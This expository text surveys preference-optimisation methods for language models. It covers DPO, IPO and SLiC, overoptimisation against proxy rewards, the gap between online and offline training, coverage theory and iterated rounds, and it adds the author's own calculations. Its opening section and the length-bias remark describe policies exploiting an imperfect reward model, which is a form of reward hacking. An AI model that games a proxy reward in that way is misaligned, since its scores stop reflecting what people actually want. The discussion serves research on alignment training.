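The equivalence between DPO and two-stage RLHF concerns their optima, but developers rarely train a language model to an optimum. They decide when to stop training and which model generates the responses, and both decisions matter a great deal.

### Too much optimisation

RLHF can make a model worse if it optimises too much against an imperfect reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human annotators. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels and optimised policies against the proxy. Too much optimisation lowered the responses' gold-standard scores, even though their proxy scores kept rising.

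In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in DPO, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR preferences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They set the KL budget with seven different values of $\beta$, so some runs could drift much further from the reference than others. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

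With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model moved furthest from the reference, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately. DPO and SLiC performed about equally well. At the same $\beta$, IPO stayed closer to the reference and its win rate fell less, with little or no decline for the largest model.

IPO's advantage fits Azar and colleagues' argument for a finite target, which in these experiments is a log-ratio gap of $1/\beta$. SLiC complicates this explanation because it also stops widening a pair's gap once it reaches $1/\beta$. Unlike SLiC, though, IPO narrows the gap if it exceeds the target (own derivation). With shared parameters, training on one pair can widen the gap on another, so this correction may be what keeps IPO near the reference.

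Runs with a wide KL budget usually produced their best summaries after a quarter of an epoch and worse ones after that. The decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so repeating the data can't have caused it. A quarter of an epoch is about 180 training steps, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 of them (own calculation).

A developer could not have used the usual training metrics to decide when to stop. Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward had a clear relationship with the win rate. The falling probability of the preferred responses wasn't a reliable sign either, because win rates improved at first as it fell and dropped only later. A length penalty changed the win-rate curve but didn't remove the decline.

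Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on RLHF, $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $a$ and $b$ are constants. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula. The fit is therefore weak evidence that DPO and RLHF follow the same law.

### Probability on unseen text

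They attribute the decline to the problem shown in the three-response example, that the loss does not determine the probability of unrated text. To observe this, they built a small tree in which a policy makes a few choices in a row, as a language model does with tokens. They trained a recurrent network on three paths through the tree, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a large share of the probability to a few paths outside the data. The amount varied between repeated DPO runs.

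They add that DPO has to estimate the value of unfinished text, as in the two-token task, and that this estimate includes tokens that never followed the text in the data. When $\beta$ is small, the highest-valued token dominates the estimate, so one overrated token is enough to give the whole continuation a high estimated value.

The exact RLHF policy depends on the same values, given the same reward (own derivation). The rise and fall in quality doesn't distinguish the two methods either, because Gao and colleagues had already studied it in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues didn't run two-stage RLHF, so their experiments show that DPO needs early stopping or a larger $\beta$, but not that it needs them more than RLHF does.

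### Fresh responses from the same votes

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss for both, so the runs differed in their data, not their algorithm.

A gold preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled four public datasets covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The offline policy trained on these labels. For the online run, a proxy preference model trained on the same labels, then labelled new pairs of responses that the policy generated during training. The online run therefore used fresh responses but no fresh gold labels, as in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters.

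Both methods showed the rise and fall. At the same KL divergence, the online policy generally won more often according to the gold model, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The online runs did better although they used one setting throughout, while the offline runs were searched over learning rates, $\beta$ and training lengths.

In the most informative test, which concerns coverage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair the online run had used, along with the proxy's labels. Training a new copy of the policy on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling the pairs slightly did no harm, but shuffling them fully gave a result hardly better than ordinary offline training, except on general chat, where it came close to the online result.

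The shuffled dataset contains the same responses and labels as the online run, so missing information can't explain the gap. The order of the data also doesn't change the minimum of the IPO loss on a fixed dataset. If both runs had reached that minimum, they would have ended with equally good policies, so the gap must come from the path that training took and where it stopped (own inference), which theorems about optima don't cover.

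Tang and colleagues next tried training an offline policy on better data, using response pairs that the final online policy had generated and the gold model had labeled. The offline policy improved only slightly on the starting model and performed far worse than the policy that generated the data. They consider this a failure of the theory, which they read as predicting an improvement over whichever policy generated the responses.

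IPO's closed form guarantees only an improvement over the reference policy, measured by win rate against the data. Suppose a good response always beats a bad one, the data contain the good response 99% of the time, and the reference policy produces it 1% of the time. The optimal IPO policy then produces the good response only 1.6% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and 60% at $\beta = 0.1$ (own calculation). A policy trained on excellent responses can therefore fall well short of them, even with perfect coverage and optimisation.

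Better classification did not convincingly explain the gap. The proxy was more accurate than the offline policies at picking the preferred response, but among the offline policies, the more accurate ones did not write better responses. The online policies wrote the best responses even though they classified the original pairs no better than chance. Likelihood displacement was strongest in the offline runs.

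The contrast between winner and loser didn't explain the online advantage either. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better of two responses, online training still did better on every dataset they tested except general chat. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled online data worked about as well as the online run, so coverage may explain the advantage for imitation even if it doesn't for IPO.

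The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as policies grew. Online training still led at 3 and 11 billion parameters, but on two of three tasks the policies trained on shuffled data came much closer. Coverage may therefore explain more of the gap in larger models. Offline training improved most when the starting model wrote at least one response in each pair.

### Online DPO against reinforcement learning

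If reinforcement learning's advantage comes from fresh responses, DPO should do about as well once it trains on them too. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* compares several online methods on article summaries, with a 770-million-parameter policy and PaLM 2 as the judge. Online DPO beat reinforcement learning in 73% of comparisons, and online IPO beat it in 79%. Online IPO beat online DPO in 61%.

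These numbers overstate the case against reinforcement learning. The researchers fixed one reinforcement learning checkpoint as a baseline, then chose the other methods' settings by how well they performed against it. Reinforcement learning also trained with a reward model, while the other methods used a preference model. Still, the result doesn't suggest that DPO's loss is the problem. The paper also proves that if preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, the RLHF optimum is a stationary point of online DPO.

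Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared offline DPO, online DPO and settings in between in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied the number of training steps, $s$, between updates of the model that writes the responses. Offline DPO never updates it, online DPO updates it at every step, and semi-online DPO updates it every 5, 10 or 100 steps. They also trained with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method used in *Aletheia*.

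They trained separate models for mathematics and for chat. For mathematics, a program checked each final answer against the correct answer. For chat, an existing reward model, Athene-RM-8B, scored responses to real user requests, and DPO was trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives accuracy on two mathematics tests, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, and the Arena-Hard score with GPT-4o as the judge.

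| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 100$ | 58.9 | 39.3 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 10$ | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, $s = 5$ | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
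| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Every method that trained on fresh responses beat offline DPO. The differences among these methods were small on mathematics and mixed on chat, where online DPO led on AlpacaEval 2 and GRPO led on Arena-Hard. Updating the model that generates responses every 100 steps ($s = 100$) was enough on mathematics but made training too unstable on chat.

This is strong evidence that the source of the responses matters more than the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning, at least for a model of this size. The reason is less clear, because each new response also came with a new label. On mathematics, that label drew on an answer key, so online training received correct information that offline training never had. On chat, the reward model had learned from human judgements that offline DPO could use only through the reward model's ranking of the original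 model's responses. Tang and colleagues gave both methods the same votes, but neither of these comparisons did.

In the mathematics runs, semi-online and online DPO also replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model during training, while offline DPO and GRPO kept the original. Some of the improvement could come from this change, which lets the model move further from the original policy. It can't explain the gap in the chat runs, which all kept a fixed reference.

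Online DPO on chat alone improved chat performance but lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4% to 35.0%. Responses also grew longer, probably because the reward model gives longer responses higher scores. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints. Adding a supervised term on the preferred responses did not help online or semi-online DPO on mathematics, because those responses hardly lost probability without it.

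### Why one round can make the next one easier

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives a theory of why fresh samples help. A policy closer to the optimum produces responses that are more informative about the optimum. Training on them brings the policy closer still, which makes the next batch more informative. The paper calls this the coverage improvement principle and proves it for log-linear policies.

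Coverage here compares how much the features of responses vary under the optimal policy and under the policy that writes the data. Let $r_k$ bound the distance between the policy's weights and the optimal weights after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst coverage constant of any policy within distance $r$. With $n$ new comparisons per round, the bound for the next round is roughly

$$r_{k+1} = \sqrt{\frac{c\,C(r_k)}{n}},$$

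where $c$ collects the remaining factors, such as the number of features. In the worst case $C(r)$ grows like $e^{2r}$, so getting closer to the optimum improves coverage quickly.

For example, with $c = 1$, $C(r) = e^{2r}$, a starting distance of 2 and 100 comparisons per round, the bound falls to 0.74, 0.21 and 0.12 over three rounds. If the starting policy had written the responses for all 300 comparisons, the bound would be 0.43. With 10 comparisons per round, the bound grows to 2.3 and then 3.3, so it doesn't guarantee progress. The bound starts to shrink at about 14 comparisons per round (own calculation).

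The paper's theorem has the same kind of threshold, since the batch must be at least proportional to the worst coverage constant at the starting distance. Above that size, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size but not on the starting coverage. The theorem gives no guarantee for smaller batches. So on-policy training doesn't remove the problem of a reference model that rarely produces good responses, because the first batch still has to contain enough of them.

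On-policy DPO saves comparisons after the threshold. Let $R$ be the largest distance the theorem allows, $C$ the coverage constant at that distance and $\varepsilon$ the acceptable error. If we ignore constants and most logarithms, offline DPO needs about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case, and on-policy DPO needs the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\varepsilon)$. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, offline DPO needs about 100,000 comparisons and on-policy DPO about 3,900 (own calculation).

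The theorem assumes that the optimal policy is in the policy class and that every new pair gets a label drawn from the true preferences. If the labels instead come from a reward model fitted once to the original votes, the policy converges to that model's preferences, and more rounds don't correct the model's mistakes. The theory therefore explains why fresh responses with new human labels help, but not why Tang and colleagues saw a benefit without new human labels (own inference).

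The paper reports a test of the idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a reward model choosing between two responses to each prompt. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 started at 32.0%. Online DPO raised it to 39.8%, then 43.2%, then 45.4% over three rounds, while three epochs of offline DPO reached 41.3%. On TL;DR with a small Pythia model, online DPO kept improving over five rounds, while offline DPO levelled off or declined after the first epoch.

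Both comparisons give online DPO more data. Its three rounds on Llama used three sets of responses and labels, whereas the offline run repeated one set three times. An offline run on three different sets of responses sampled from the starting model would show how much of online DPO's lead comes from better coverage and how much from more distinct pairs.

### When repeated rounds reinforce themselves

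The coverage theory assumes a fixed goal, the RLHF optimum for the original reference policy. With IPO, changing the policy $\mu$ that generates the responses also changes the goal, because IPO rewards a response for its win rate against $\mu$.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 90% of the time. A beats both of the others, but if $\mu$ is uniform, B has the higher average win rate, 0.60 against 0.57, so IPO with a uniform reference makes B the most probable response. If C instead makes up 10% of the data and A and B 45% each, A's win rate is 0.56 and B's is 0.50, so A becomes the most probable (own calculation). *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that no single sampling distribution ranks the response that beats every other first for all sets of preferences that have one, though for each such set, some distribution does.

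If preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, this reordering doesn't happen, and IPO ranks responses correctly however they are sampled. But sampling still affects how strongly the policy favors one response over another. Comparisons with a terrible response hardly distinguish two good ones, since both nearly always win. Sampling the good responses more often makes the policy favor the better one more strongly, so the policy becomes more concentrated.

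The paper then lets each round's policy shape the next. In the report's notation, the update is

$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\log\pi_t(y) + (1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{1}{\beta}\,p(y\succ\mu_t) + \text{constant}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how strongly the reference follows the current policy, and $\lambda$ is the share of the sampling distribution $\mu_t$ that comes from the current policy.

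If preferences form a cycle, the policy can oscillate forever. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, the reference is uniform and fixed, and every response comes from the current policy. The policy keeps oscillating if $\beta$ is below 0.17 and is certain to converge if $\beta$ is above 0.26 (own calculation from the paper's conditions). Mixing in older data or keeping the reference fixed makes convergence easier.

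With consistent preferences, the policy can collapse onto one response. If $\alpha = 1$, each round adds its reward to those from earlier rounds. For two responses with an 80% preference, a uniform starting reference and $\beta = 1$, IPO gives the favourite a probability of 0.57 after one round and 0.95 after ten. Two-stage RLHF and DPO both reach 0.999 after five rounds if their references move in the same way (own calculation). A moving reference therefore changes the result of both methods without making them differ from each other.

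The paper's simulations show both oscillation and collapse on thousands of small preference tables built from human ratings, but the researchers didn't train a language model. Cycles also look more common in these tables than they really are, because the researchers picked a random quality, such as helpfulness or correctness, for each comparison.

Some evidence from language models supports the warning about moving references, though the differences are small. REBEL fits reward differences and uses the previous round's policy as its reference. In the Llama-3-8B experiments of *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 43.8% after three rounds to 42.9% after five. A version that subtracts some of the reward already learned was still improving, at 44.1%.

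Lanchantin and colleagues found the opposite on mathematics. Online DPO with a fixed reference was more likely to collapse into very short answers, and updating the reference made training more stable. The theory assumes that each round reaches its exact optimum, but their model took only a few steps between updates, so the moving reference may have slowed the policy's changes. Even with these updates, the model's choice of next token became much less varied during training.
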